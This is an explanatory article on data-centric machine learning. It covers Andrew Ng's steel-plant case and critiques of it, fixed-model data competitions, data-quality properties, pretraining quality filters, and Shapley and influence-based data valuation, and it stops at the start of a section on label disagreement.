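# Data-centric machine learning: when better training data matters more than a better model

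## What data-centric machine learning claims

Data-centric machine learning is an approach to building machine-learning systems in which developers improve the training data and leave the model as it is. Its supporters hold that this often raises performance more than a better model would. The name came into use in 2021, when the computer scientist Andrew Ng began to promote the idea to companies outside the internet industry, such as manufacturers and hospitals. For decades before that, most researchers had taken a dataset as given and competed to build better models for it. The idea has since spread from collections of a few hundred photographs to the web-scale text used to train language models, where the evidence is more mixed.

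### How a system learns from examples

A steel plant might use a camera to photograph every sheet on its production line and a program to decide whether each sheet has a defect. To build the program, people collect photographs and attach the right answer, called a label, to each one, instead of writing rules for recognising a scratch. The label can be "scratch", "no defect", or a rectangle drawn around the flaw. A photograph with its label is an example, and a collection of examples is a dataset.

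The model is a mathematical function that takes a photograph and outputs a prediction. Its size is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, it contains. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce this error, called the loss. A common choice of loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. One full pass over the dataset is called an epoch.

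A model can do well on the photographs it was trained on and fail on new ones. Developers therefore set aside some labelled photographs, called the test set, and use them only to score the model. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the model gets right. A benchmark is a test set that many teams share so that they can compare their models.

The model recipe is everything developers choose apart from the data and the compute. It includes the architecture (how the function is laid out), the training procedure, and the settings of both, called hyperparameters. Compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

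Most plants have too few photographs to train a good model from scratch, so they can start from a model that someone else has already trained on a very large general collection. That first and largest stage is called pretraining. The plant then trains the model further on its own photographs, which is called fine-tuning. Language models go through the same stages. Their pretraining data is mostly web text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). It needs no human labels because the model learns to predict the next token, which is already in the text.

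### Two ways to improve it

Suppose the inspection model judges 76 sheets in 100 correctly and the plant needs 90. In model-centric work, the engineers keep the same photographs and change the model recipe by trying another architecture, searching for better hyperparameters or altering the training procedure. In data-centric work, they keep the recipe and change the data by correcting labels, throwing out blurred pictures and photographing more of the rare defects. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence*. They also remark that "data-centric machine learning" might have been a better name than the usual "data-centric AI", since artificial intelligence includes methods, such as logic programming, that do not learn from data.

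Jakubik and colleagues divide data-centric work into refining the data a team already has and extending it with new examples, measurements or labels. Some of this work happens before the team has any pictures to label. In *Imaging Systems for Data-Centric AI Development*, Ng suggests that inspection teams look at the object themselves from the camera's angle. If a person can see the defect but the photograph does not show it clearly, the team can probably improve the lighting or the camera, which is often quicker than adjusting the network.

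In *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023) define the field more broadly. They collect several definitions, find its scope ambiguous, and settle on a definition that covers data maintenance after launch and even the prompts that people type into a finished language model. That breadth suits a survey, but an experiment needs the narrower definition because it has to keep one thing constant while varying another.

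A team that doubles its photographs and trains for the same number of epochs also doubles the compute, so a better score could come from the extra data or the extra compute. With a few thousand photographs, the added expense is small and rarely a concern. For language models, compute is a major expense, and a fair comparison of datasets has to hold it equal.

### The steel plant

Ng co-founded Google Brain, a research group, and the online-course company Coursera, and later founded Landing AI, which sells software for visual inspection. On 24 March 2021 he gave an online talk built around a steel plant that wanted to detect 39 types of defect in steel sheets. The plant's model was right 76.2% of the time, and the target was 90%. Engineers worked on the model for two months without improving its accuracy. A Landing AI team worked on the data for two weeks and reached 93.1%, reducing errors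 from about 24 in 100 to 7, according to the figures in Wodecki (2022), *Google Brain's Andrew Ng says data-centric approach boosts AI success*, a report on a later telling of the story.

*The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (Ng, 2021) describes one problem with the data, inconsistent labels. Among roughly 10,000 images, about 30 showed a "foreign particle" defect, specks of lubricant on the steel. Two labelers drew rectangles around the specks in different ways. Both ways were reasonable, but together they gave the model contradictory training examples. A Landing AI engineer noticed the mismatch and persuaded the labelers to adopt one convention. This took two days and fixed a problem that other teams had missed for months.

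This is a good story about labels, but most of the 16.9-point gain must have come from other changes. Thirty images in 10,000 are 0.3%, so they could change accuracy by only about 0.3 points in a test set with the same mix. Even if the plant averaged its accuracy over the 39 defect types, one type could change the average by at most 2.6 points.

The recipe was not strictly fixed either. *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021), Landing AI's own account of what appears to be the same project, reports that the team spent some time on model iterations, though "less than 10%" of its total. It puts the old model at 70% to 80%, below the plant's human inspectors, and the new one at 93%.

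Ng also cited two other Landing AI projects, one on defects in solar panels and one on surface inspection. He said only that data work improved the solar project much more than model work did. *Data-Centric and Model-Centric AI* (Hamid, 2023), which takes the March talk as its frame of reference, reports that data work improved accuracy and speed of learning more than model work did in both projects. Of the three projects, only the steel plant has usable numbers.

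### Better data and more data

An older, similar-sounding thesis is that more data matters more than a better model. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several learning algorithms on up to a billion words of text to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". All of the algorithms kept improving as the text grew, and a weak one with a lot of text beat a strong one with little. In 2009 Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued in the essay "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" that simple models with web-scale data do better than elaborate models with less.

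Their claim is about the quantity of data, while Ng's is mostly about its quality, and the two can lead to opposite advice. In his slides for *The Data-centric AI Approach*, Ng recommends throwing out noisy examples and notes that more data is not always better. In many industries, more data is not available anyway. A factory may have made only 50 defective phones, as Ng pointed out in MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'*, and a hospital may have few X-rays of a rare condition.

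Learning theory gives a reason why consistent labels can make up for having few examples. Ng's example was a camera that inspects pills for scratches. If the labelers mark a pill as defective whenever its scratch is longer than 2.5 millimetres, the model only has to find that threshold, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If the labelers follow no consistent rule, the part of the error that more examples can remove shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. To cut that error tenfold, a team needs ten times as many examples if its labels are consistent and a hundred times as many if they are not. These rates hold under idealised conditions and leave out constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many photographs a real plant needs, but they are consistent with Ng's experience that 50 or 100 clean images of a defect are sometimes enough.

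The disagreement is smaller where data is plentiful. Ng recalled that at large consumer internet companies he could feed an algorithm noisy data from a hundred million images and let the errors average out. He still saw a use for careful data work there, because even a huge dataset has few examples of some cases, such as rare search queries or, for self-driving cars, pedestrians behaving strangely.

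### The argument in four steps

Ng explains the reasoning most fully in his June 2021 talk *From Big Data to Good Data with Andrew Ng*. His argument has four premises.

1. The model recipe is near its ceiling. For many short-term commercial applications Ng called the code "almost a solved problem": a team can download a standard open-source network and it will do.
2. The data hold defects that people can find and fix.
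3. Fixing them gains more than the same effort on the recipe. Ng's own wording was a little weaker. Once a team has chosen reasonable hyperparameters, he said, work on the data will often bring "at least as much progress" as the same time spent trying out the latest algorithm.
4. Developers neglect this work all the same. Ng skimmed the abstracts of 100 recent machine-learning papers and counted 99 on models and one on data augmentation, the practice of making extra examples by altering existing ones.

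Ng limited the claim from the start. In *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2* (2021), a letter published on the day of the March talk, he said it applied especially to datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples. In June he added that his advice was more for commercial projects than for new research.

The conclusion depends on comparing how much the same effort achieves when it goes into the data and when it goes into the model. A mature recipe and a faulty dataset make it likely that work on the data will help more, but they do not prove it. A dataset can be full of errors that barely reduce accuracy, and a recipe that suits most images can still be wrong for images of steel. The neglect of data work explains why easy gains would still be available after decades of machine learning, but it adds nothing to the comparison.

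Ng's count of papers also has a more innocent explanation. Researchers who publish for a general audience have good reason to work on things many people can use. A better architecture is useful to everyone who downloads it, while a consistent way of drawing rectangles around lubricant is useful to one steel plant. If that is why researchers favor models, the 99 papers on models are partly why the first premise holds, since the standard networks became good enough to download because so many people had worked on them. The plant still has to fix its own labels.

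### What "matters more" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

Where a plant manager should direct the next week of work depends on what the team has already done. In the steel case, two weeks of work on the data produced a large improvement after months of unsuccessful work on the model.

Another question is how much of the field's past progress came from data. Zha and colleagues use the GPT language models as an example. GPT-3 made only minor changes to GPT-2's neural architecture, and its developers focused on building a much larger, high-quality dataset. But GPT-3 was also a far larger model and took far more compute to train, so the example does not show how much of the improvement came from the data. Researchers have tried to measure data's share of progress in language models directly, and a later section covers their results.

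Proponents also complain that the field gives data too little attention. Ng's 99 papers bear loosely on this. Hamid also describes a poll during the March talk, in which Ng asked the audience whether to improve the code or the data at the steel plant. About 80% of some 2,000 voters chose the data. People who signed up for a talk on the subject are not a fair sample of developers, but the result is still in some tension with the statement in Ng's letter that many teams instinctively try to improve the code. It suggests that people can believe in data work without making a habit of it.

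Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If model design accounts for most of the progress since 1990, its easy improvements may be used up, and the next week might be better spent on data. Ng takes roughly this position. He credits the model-centric approach with tremendous progress over 30 years and argues that its success is the reason to turn to the data now. Finding that data contributed only a modest share of past gains would not refute him, and the steel plant example does not measure that share.

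### Problems with the evidence

Ng was the leading advocate of data-centric work and also sold tools for it. Kahn (2022), in *Deep learning pioneer Andrew Ng says companies should get 'data-centric'*, describes Landing AI's product as software that lets people without coding skills build and maintain AI systems. The company's account of the steel project carries a sales address on every page, and in September 2026 LandingAI's web page *Data-Centric AI* still led from the general argument to its inspection software. This doesn't make the numbers false, but the public saw the projects an interested party chose to show, and a firm has little reason to advertise a customer whose labels were already good.

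Hamid makes the related objection that success stories from isolated projects cannot prove that one approach is superior. He asks for a comparison "in every possible application", which he admits no study could carry out. That standard is too strict, because even a small sample of projects would be informative if nobody had picked them for their outcomes.

The efforts are also hard to compare. The figures of two weeks and two months measure calendar time, which is a poor measure of work. Landing AI's engineers came with software built for the purpose. The process that the company describes also relies on the plant's own experts to review and approve labels, and on temporary workers hired locally to do much of the labelling. Nobody has published the hours on either side, and the ranking could change depending on whether effort is measured in money, compute or the working time of skilled people.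 In fairness to Ng, the other approach produced no gain, so an improvement of 16.9 points would justify almost any amount of effort.

A harder problem is that data and recipe affect each other. Write S(r, d) for the score of recipe r on data d. The steel case reports two differences from the starting point:

- new recipe, old data: S(r₁, d₀) − S(r₀, d₀) = 0
- old recipe, new data: S(r₀, d₁) − S(r₀, d₀) = 16.9

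(The second line treats Landing AI's small amount of model work as none.) The comparison lacks S(r₁, d₁), the score of the alternative recipes on the repaired data. If labelers contradict each other, a better architecture may have nothing consistent to learn and so show no advantage until someone fixes the labels. If the rejected recipes had reached 96% on the clean data, model work would have added nearly three points after the repair and nothing before it. The two months of failed model work therefore show only that the recipe was at its ceiling on the original labels.

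The test set presents a similar difficulty. If the same labelers had marked the test photographs just as inconsistently, relabeling them by an agreed convention would raise the measured accuracy even of an unchanged model. Landing AI gives its before and after figures without describing how it labeled the test photographs, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gain came from more consistent test labels.

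### Contests that fix the model

One reply is to stop developers from changing the model. Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI and Landing AI ran such a competition from June to September 2021 (17 June to 4 September, according to *Analytics India Magazine*). The task was to recognise handwritten Roman numerals from 1 to 10. Every contestant had to use the same network, a standard image model called a ResNet, and could change only the images and labels. The finished dataset could hold no more than 10,000 images. Contestants began with about 2,900, according to *How I Won the First Data-centric AI Competition* by Roy, one of the winners, or 1,500, according to the introduction to GoDataDriven's *How We Won the First Data-centric AI Competition*. The organisers scored the results on a hidden test set.

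*DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, compared with 90.2% for people. Contestants had closed about five-sixths of the gap to human performance without changing the network. Choosing which images to keep and generating altered copies of them worked better than finding and repairing wrong labels, the approach the organisers had expected to win. Successful contestants tended to repeat the same steps: pick some seed images, make variations, train the model, look at its errors, and find more images like the ones it had got wrong.

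That result supports Ng's general point but qualifies one of his premises. Much of the gain came from better selection and greater variety, so data work involves more than correcting "defects that people can find and fix". Entrants could also make the dataset several times larger, so quantity and quality rose together. The organisers report the best of some 2,500 submissions, which shows what is possible rather than what one team is likely to gain in two weeks.

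Mazumder and colleagues turned the format into DataPerf, a set of benchmarks that fix the architecture, hyperparameters and scoring and let only the data vary. MLCommons, a nonprofit with more than 50 members, maintains it. DataPerf's many authors include Ng, but also researchers from Harvard, Google, Meta and other institutions that don't sell inspection software. The first version had five tasks: choosing training examples for speech, choosing them for images, finding faulty data, buying data, and writing prompts for image generators.

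In the contest's speech task, contestants choose at most 25 or at most 60 recordings from a large, error-prone collection of spoken words, some of them cut off halfway. A fixed pair of simple classifiers then learns to recognise five words in each of three languages. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both false alarms and misses. Mazumder and colleagues ran two selection methods as a starting point. One tried different subsets and kept the best, and the other used a program called Cleanlab to reject recordings that looked like errors. In English, Cleanlab's 25 recordings scored 0.49 and the other method's 60 scored 0.41, so a better choice of examples more than made up for having fewer. In Portuguese, the larger set scored higher, 0.52 to 0.47. In Indonesian, the two methods came within about 0.01 of each other at either size. Even with the same kind of model throughout,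 the value of careful selection depended heavily on the language.

Contests like these address the complaint about hand-picked cases and remove the doubt about whether someone quietly improved the model. They can rank data methods against one another and show that data work alone is enough for a large gain. But because no one in them holds the data fixed and spends the same number of hours improving the model, they can't show that model work would have gained less.

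Some studies compare improving the data with improving the model, but they have their own bias. *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, from a course at MIT, cites one that used CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs. As the share of wrong labels rose, simple methods that changed the dataset gave much more accurate models than elaborate training methods meant to tolerate the errors. An experiment that introduces label errors naturally favours methods that look for them. The section on labels covers how often real datasets have such errors and how much correcting them helps.

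### Taking turns

The MIT course teaches students to improve both the data and the model. They explore the data and fix the basic problems, train a first model, use that model to find further faults in the data, and only then try other models on the improved dataset. A team can repeat the last two steps several times. The teachers warn against going straight from the first model to a better one, though they admit this is tempting.

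In practice, alternating between work on the model and work on the data helps with the problem of joint tuning. In *What is data-centric AI, how does it compare to the conventional modeling paradigm*, Raschka points out that a team that changes both at once cannot tell which change helped. If it alternates, each round shows how much one kind of work helps at that stage. The team can also retry a recipe on the new labels after it brought no improvement on the old ones, a test missing from the steel case. Raschka would improve the data first, because better data benefits every model the team tries later, and leave fine adjustments to the model until a good dataset exists.

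In Ng's working method, the team sorts the model's errors by type after each round of training. If the model does badly on scratches, the team first looks at the scratch photographs. The labels may be inconsistent about how long a scratch must be, or there may be too few examples. But the photographs may also be clean and plentiful, and then the sensible next step is to change the model.

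## What counts as good data

At the steel plant, a good photograph was one that helped a program find defects. An accountant counting the sheets that left the factory could have used the blurred photographs just as well. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang and Strong, 1996) defines good data as data that are "fit for use by data consumers", the people who work with them, and researchers still use this definition. On this view, the same records can be good for one task and bad for another.

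Wang and Strong worked out the details by asking users. They collected 179 attributes of data from 137 people who used data at work, then mailed a questionnaire on 118 attributes to 1,500 business-school graduates and received 355 usable replies. Accuracy ranked as the most important attribute, but the final list had 15 dimensions in four groups. Intrinsic quality, which includes accuracy and objectivity, belongs to the data themselves, while contextual quality, which includes relevance and timeliness, depends on the task. The other two groups concern how clearly a system presents the data and how easily people can access them.

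When Wang and Strong asked 18 people to sort the dimensions of data quality into piles, 12 put completeness with relevance and only four put it with accuracy, where Wang and Strong had expected it. Grouping it with relevance makes sense because completeness depends on how the data will be used. A customer list without telephone numbers is complete for a mailing but not for a call centre.

Some data faults are worse in machine learning, where a training program takes the place of the human user. One New York bank in the article had a credit-risk database that was only 60% complete, so anyone who used it had to double-check it. A person who sees a salary of 4,000,000 in a table of dollar amounts may also guess that the figure is in yen, but a training program fits the model to whatever numbers it receives.

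### Five properties

Most faults that developers describe in training data concern label accuracy, consistency, coverage, redundancy or relevance. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI systems for fields such as health, conservation and credit in India, the United States and several African countries. The interviewees described cases of nearly all five faults.

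Label accuracy is the share of labels that match the truth, or the best available standard for it. A developer working on credit assessment in India estimated that 10% to 15% of insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong. A model trained on those decisions also learns the mistakes, and the developer saw no way to correct them.

Consistency means that people follow the same procedure every time they record or label something. Labels can be consistent but wrong if everyone follows the same mistaken rule, and they can be inconsistent even when each is defensible, as with the two ways of drawing rectangles around specks of lubricant. Measurements can be inconsistent too. In an American wildlife project, field workers often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then logged positions every hour instead of every five minutes and made the data useless for the model.

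Coverage is how well a dataset represents the situations and people the system will meet. A health-care developer in India asked whether a team could take 90% of its data from one hospital and expect the model to work for the entire world. Random sampling does not always ensure good coverage. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha, 2022) gives the example of a system that looks for secondary infections in intensive care. Most patients have none, so a random sample contains few infected patients and the model tends to predict "not infected".

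A dataset has little redundancy if each example adds something the others lack. If the steel plant's camera takes ten pictures of every passing sheet, 10,000 photographs show only 1,000 sheets. Training on the repeats takes extra compute, and if pictures of one sheet end up in both the training set and the test set, the test score will be too high. But repetition can also be useful. Jarrahi and colleagues recommend oversampling, which means showing the model rare or difficult cases more often than they occur.

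Data is relevant when the examples match the task. An American clean-energy developer first trained a model on satellite data from the northeastern United States. The terrain, clouds and pollution were different in the region where the developer intended to use the model, so it could not be applied there, and better labels for the northeastern images would not have helped.

A program can find exact duplicates without information about what the data are for. Measuring label accuracy requires trusted answers to compare against, and judging coverage or relevance requires a description of where the system will be used.

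### When cleaner data is worse

Some of the developers in the interviews had trained models to detect eye disease using spotless images, and the models scored highly during development. In use, small specks of dust on the images made the models miss the disease. The training data was clean by ordinary standards, but its coverage was poor because it lacked images with the dust found in real clinics.

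A few teams deliberately added noise to their training images. One health-care developer told Sambasivan and colleagues that this often lowers the quality of the dataset but makes the model "robust enough to ignore that image". If quality means fitness for use, the added noise raised it. Ng's advice to throw out noisy examples therefore shouldn't apply when the noise is in the image rather than the label and is of a kind the clinic will produce. A dusty picture of a diseased eye labeled "diseased" helps the model learn to ignore dust, but a healthy eye labeled "diseased" because someone mistook a speck for a lesion teaches it to treat dust as a sign of disease. The interviews include no accuracy figures for the eye-disease models, so they show how this failure happens but not how large it was.

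Developers of language models commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data, assuming that a model trained on abuse will write abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using Olmo-1B, a small open model. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture and used an automatic rater to score the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100. On prompts from the Toxigen test set, the score rose from 41.4 with no 4chan text to 49.5 with 10%.

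Toxicity was much easier to remove from the 10% model than from the clean one. The team mainly used steering, which meant finding directions in the model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text and shifting the activity away from the toxic side while the model wrote. Weak steering lowered the toxicity scores to 36.3 for the clean model and 16.3 for the 10% model. DPO, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left the clean model at 38.9 and the 10% model at 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers left the two models less than two points apart.

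Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. In a tiny artificial model, they found that a rare feature overlapped heavily with others, and that the overlap shrank as they added more examples of it to the data. If the same happens with toxicity, a model that has seen little of it has no separate direction for it, and steering against it damages unrelated abilities.

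This damage raises the loss on ordinary text, so a fair comparison has to account for it. On Toxigen, the clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, which raised its loss from 2.60 to 2.88. The 10% model reached 16.3 at a loss of 2.65. On a second test set, Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage nearly vanished under heavier steering, with the 10% model scoring 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model 13.3 at 2.88. The mixtures with more 4chan text were also larger, up to 25.7 billion tokens against 20.1 billion, so they took more compute. The finding may not carry over to models of commercial size. It does show that the value of the toxic text depended on what the developers did after pretraining, and a team that planned to release the model without further training would have been right to leave it out.

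### Filters that stand in for quality

Web-scale datasets are too large for people to read, so developers often filter them with a classifier. They train it to distinguish a small, trusted collection from raw web text, use it to score every web page, and keep the pages with the highest scores. Some later filters use a language model to assess the pages. The score is a proxy for quality, and two experiments show where it stops being a good proxy.

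Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, filtered Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, at six levels of strictness that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. The filter used pages that Reddit users had linked to as its trusted collection. Each filtered set was 40 gigabytes, so stricter filtering did not reduce the amount of training data, and every model had 1.3 billion parameters and the same settings. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. On almost every task, a less strict filter did better than the strictest one. The exact turning point is uncertain because accuracy on several tasks stayed near chance and the error bars do not cover variation between training runs.

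Gao attributed the decline to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people select hard on it. One test tracked the share of book-like documents as filtering became stricter. If the filter recognised good writing in general, that share should have grown as the junk disappeared. Instead, it stayed about level until the filter was discarding some 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. The filter was selecting for resemblance to pages that people share on Reddit. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) summarises research indicating that such filters can also remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language. Filtering can therefore raise the data's score on one property while reducing its coverage.

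To study what these filters select, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several trusted collections. As the filters became stricter, the models generally answered more questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In most cases, though, they became better at predicting the trusted text only up to a point, and then became worse. With two of the collections, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages. These results are evidence against developers' usual explanation for such gains, that the filtered text resembles the trusted text, because training on similar text should also have made the models better at predicting the trusted text.

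This happens because an ideal classifier gives a document x the score r/(1 + r), where r = p_trusted(x)/p_web(x) is how many times as likely x is in the trusted collection as on the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 10% of the trusted collection and 10% of the web, and another makes up 1% of the collection and 0.01% of the web. The ratios are 1 and 100. A strict filter keeps the second kind and drops the first, although the trusted collection contains ten times as much of the first. The filtered data therefore resembles only the trusted documents that are least like the ordinary web. When the researchers split one trusted collection into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top tenth and sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the most similar to the science questions.

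In another experiment, a model trained on the top 1% of pages ranked by a filter scored 53.8%, while one trained on the high-quality set used to guide that filter scored 50.1%. Nait Saada and colleagues take this to mean that filtering can do better than collecting more high-quality text. But to make the high-quality set large enough for training, they built it from the top 20% of web pages under an earlier filter. The experiment therefore partly compares a strict filter with a lenient one, and a large set of hand-picked text might have done better than either.

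Stricter filtering mostly helped here, unlike in Gao's results, probably because the tests differed. Gao averaged over 13 varied tasks, some of which drew on novels or medical research. Nait Saada and colleagues relied mainly on one science test, and several of their trusted collections consisted of questions and answers. When they used a collection of mathematical web pages instead, accuracy also dipped at the strictest setting.

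### Whether the claim is circular

Jarrahi and colleagues call the performance of the model "the ultimate measure of data quality". Taken literally, this is a problem for data-centric machine learning, because it makes the claim that good data improve performance true by definition. No experiment could refute that claim, and engineers could not use it to decide what to do before training.

A team can avoid this problem by measuring a dataset's properties separately from the data's effect on a trained model. It can measure some properties before training, such as how often two labelers agree, what share of the records come from one hospital, or how many documents are duplicates. The claim that raising agreement between labelers will improve accuracy on a task is then a prediction, and it can be false. Such a prediction failed in Gao's experiment, where the classifier's score was available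 before training and, past a certain point, higher scores went with lower accuracy. A similar prediction failed for the spotless eye images.

*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) turns 20 measures from two international standards into software that runs before training. Most of the measures are simple ratios, such as the share of values inside a permitted range or the share of rows with no missing entry. The researchers then added errors to tables of real and artificial data. As the errors increased, both the quality scores and the performance of models that used the data fell. This shows that the measures can track damage, but because the researchers added the errors themselves, it doesn't show how much harm the errors in an ordinary table do. Many of the measures also need a clean reference dataset or an expert to set the permitted range,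 so using them still requires knowing what the data are for.

Jung and colleagues point to Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires the data used to develop high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. An inspector can check a dataset for these properties without first training a model on it.

The definition of quality can become circular again if a team drops each property that fails to help and says it was never part of quality. To avoid this, the team has to state the purpose and the property before training. It can also use a demanding test of effect, such as one that Nait Saada and colleagues call data-conditioning. A clean dataset passes if a model trained on it predicts dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the same amount of dirty text. With perfect training, a clean dataset could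 at best match the dirty one, because the best preparation for predicting a kind of text is that text. It can do better only if it is easier to learn from. When the researchers made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, the cleaner versions mostly passed. Text selected by the quality filters showed no such pattern, which suggests that the filters pick out style or subject more than anything that makes text easier to learn from.

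### What a single example is worth

Researchers have also developed data valuation methods, which measure the effect of individual examples. The most obvious one, called leave-one-out, is to remove one example, train again, and see how far the score drops. It doesn't work well for duplicated examples, because the score barely changes when another copy remains in the training data.

Suppose a training set has three examples, A, B and C, and A and B are identical. The model's accuracy is 50% with no data, which is chance, 60% with C alone, 70% with one or both copies but not C, and 80% with C and at least one copy. Removing either A or B from the full set doesn't lower accuracy, because the other copy remains, while removing C lowers it by 10 points. Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B zero points each and C 10, which leaves 20 of the 30 points of improvement unexplained.

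Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed a solution from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. They treat the examples as players and the model's score as the proceeds. The rule follows from three conditions. An example that never changes the score gets nothing, two examples that always contribute equally get the same, and values for separate test questions add up to the value for the whole test. These fix the formula up to a constant multiplier, and the usual choice of multiplier makes the values sum to the total improvement:

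φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the value of example i, n is the number of examples, V(S) is the score after training on the set S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the chance that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. The value is thus the average gain from adding i, taken over all possible orders. Three examples have six orders:

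| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each example is worth 10 points, and together they account for the full 30. Deleting B doubles A's value to 20, although A itself hasn't changed. The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to which examples the team can delete. A and C have equal values, yet removing A leaves the total at 30, while removing C lowers it to 20.

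Ghorbani and Zou stress that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm and the performance measure as well as the rest of the data. In one experiment, a model predicted colon cancer from the records of patients at 22 British health centres, and the records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but Nottingham patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this explains the negative value, and the records may still have been accurate. In other tests, examples with wrong labels had some of the lowest values, so a person checking the lowest values first found them sooner than with leave-one-out.

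### Valuation at scale

Computing the exact Shapley value requires a training run for every possible subset of the data. Three examples have eight subsets, and 30 have more than a billion. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the average from random orders and stop partway through an order once further examples add almost nothing. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) developed other approximations in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. In *Chunked Data Shapley*, Loizou and Tsoumakos (2025) value blocks of rows in a table instead of single rows. They report that their method runs 80 to 2,300 times faster than two earlier approximations, but it doesn't show which row in a block is at fault.

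Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They start from one finished model and estimate how the loss on some validation data, V, would change if a training example z counted slightly more:

influence of z ≈ −∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients, written ∇L, give the directions in which moving the model's parameters would raise the loss on V and on z. H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A negative result means more weight on z would lower the validation loss. Because the method approximates leave-one-out, it has the same trouble with duplicates. It can also fail on small datasets. In very small trials, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) found that influence scores ranked data roughly in reverse order of measured usefulness in several subject areas, perhaps because the curvature estimate was poor.

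For language models, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, compute values while the model trains. At each step, their simplest version checks whether the adjustment from a training example also lowers the loss on the validation data, and it adds up the results over the whole run. With enough memory this takes hardly longer than normal training. Wang and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 and the Pile, a large text collection that its makers had already curated, and about 16% of the data received negative values. When they removed that part and trained again, the model learned faster and ended up better. They also found that general text contributed most early in training and text close to the target task contributed most later, so even within one run an example has no fixed worth. (Whole datasets can change rank as compute grows, which a later section covers.)

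*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the method requires developers to have the validation data before training starts. If a team later wants its model to do something else, the values it computed will be for the wrong purpose.

Influence methods have also been applied to pretraining, as *GRASP* (2026) recounts, but they do not always pick out the examples a person would expect. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation on language-model pretraining, found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property under study. The results varied with the property, model size and the version of the method. When these methods are used to trace where a model got a fact, the most influential passages do not always state that fact, though *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language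 Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that this gap narrows in larger models.

Developers can therefore use these scores to find candidates for removal or to investigate why a model behaves as it does, but they still have to test any change to the dataset by training a model on the changed version. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that influenced a model most in the past may not be the best ones to show it next. In the example above, A alone raises accuracy by 20 points, and adding B after that doesn't raise it further.

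## Wrong and inconsistent labels

Examples with wrong labels had some of the lowest values in Ghorbani and Zou's tests, and the harm they do is easier to calculate than the harm from most other data faults. That harm depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but more on what caused the errors.

Suppose two people at the steel plant label photographs of scratches. One sometimes presses the wrong key and saves a scratch as "no defect". These errors are random, because they affect photographs by chance. The other has never learned to recognise a scratch under a film of oil and marks every such scratch "no defect". These errors are systematic, and anyone who knows about the oil can predict them.

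The two also draw rectangles differently. When three scratches are close together, one person draws a single rectangle around the group and the other three tight ones. Neither is wrong, because the instructions don't cover this case. Ng's slides show labelers disagreeing over the size and number of rectangles, and over whether a mark is a "chip" or a "scratch".

*Label Errors*, a lecture from MIT's course on data-centric AI, lists causes of wrong labels including clicking the wrong button, mismeasurement, incompetence and bad predictions from another model. Wrong clicks are mostly random, but a model that supplies labels is more likely to introduce systematic errors because it tends to make the same mistake on similar images.

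### Disagreement over the instructions

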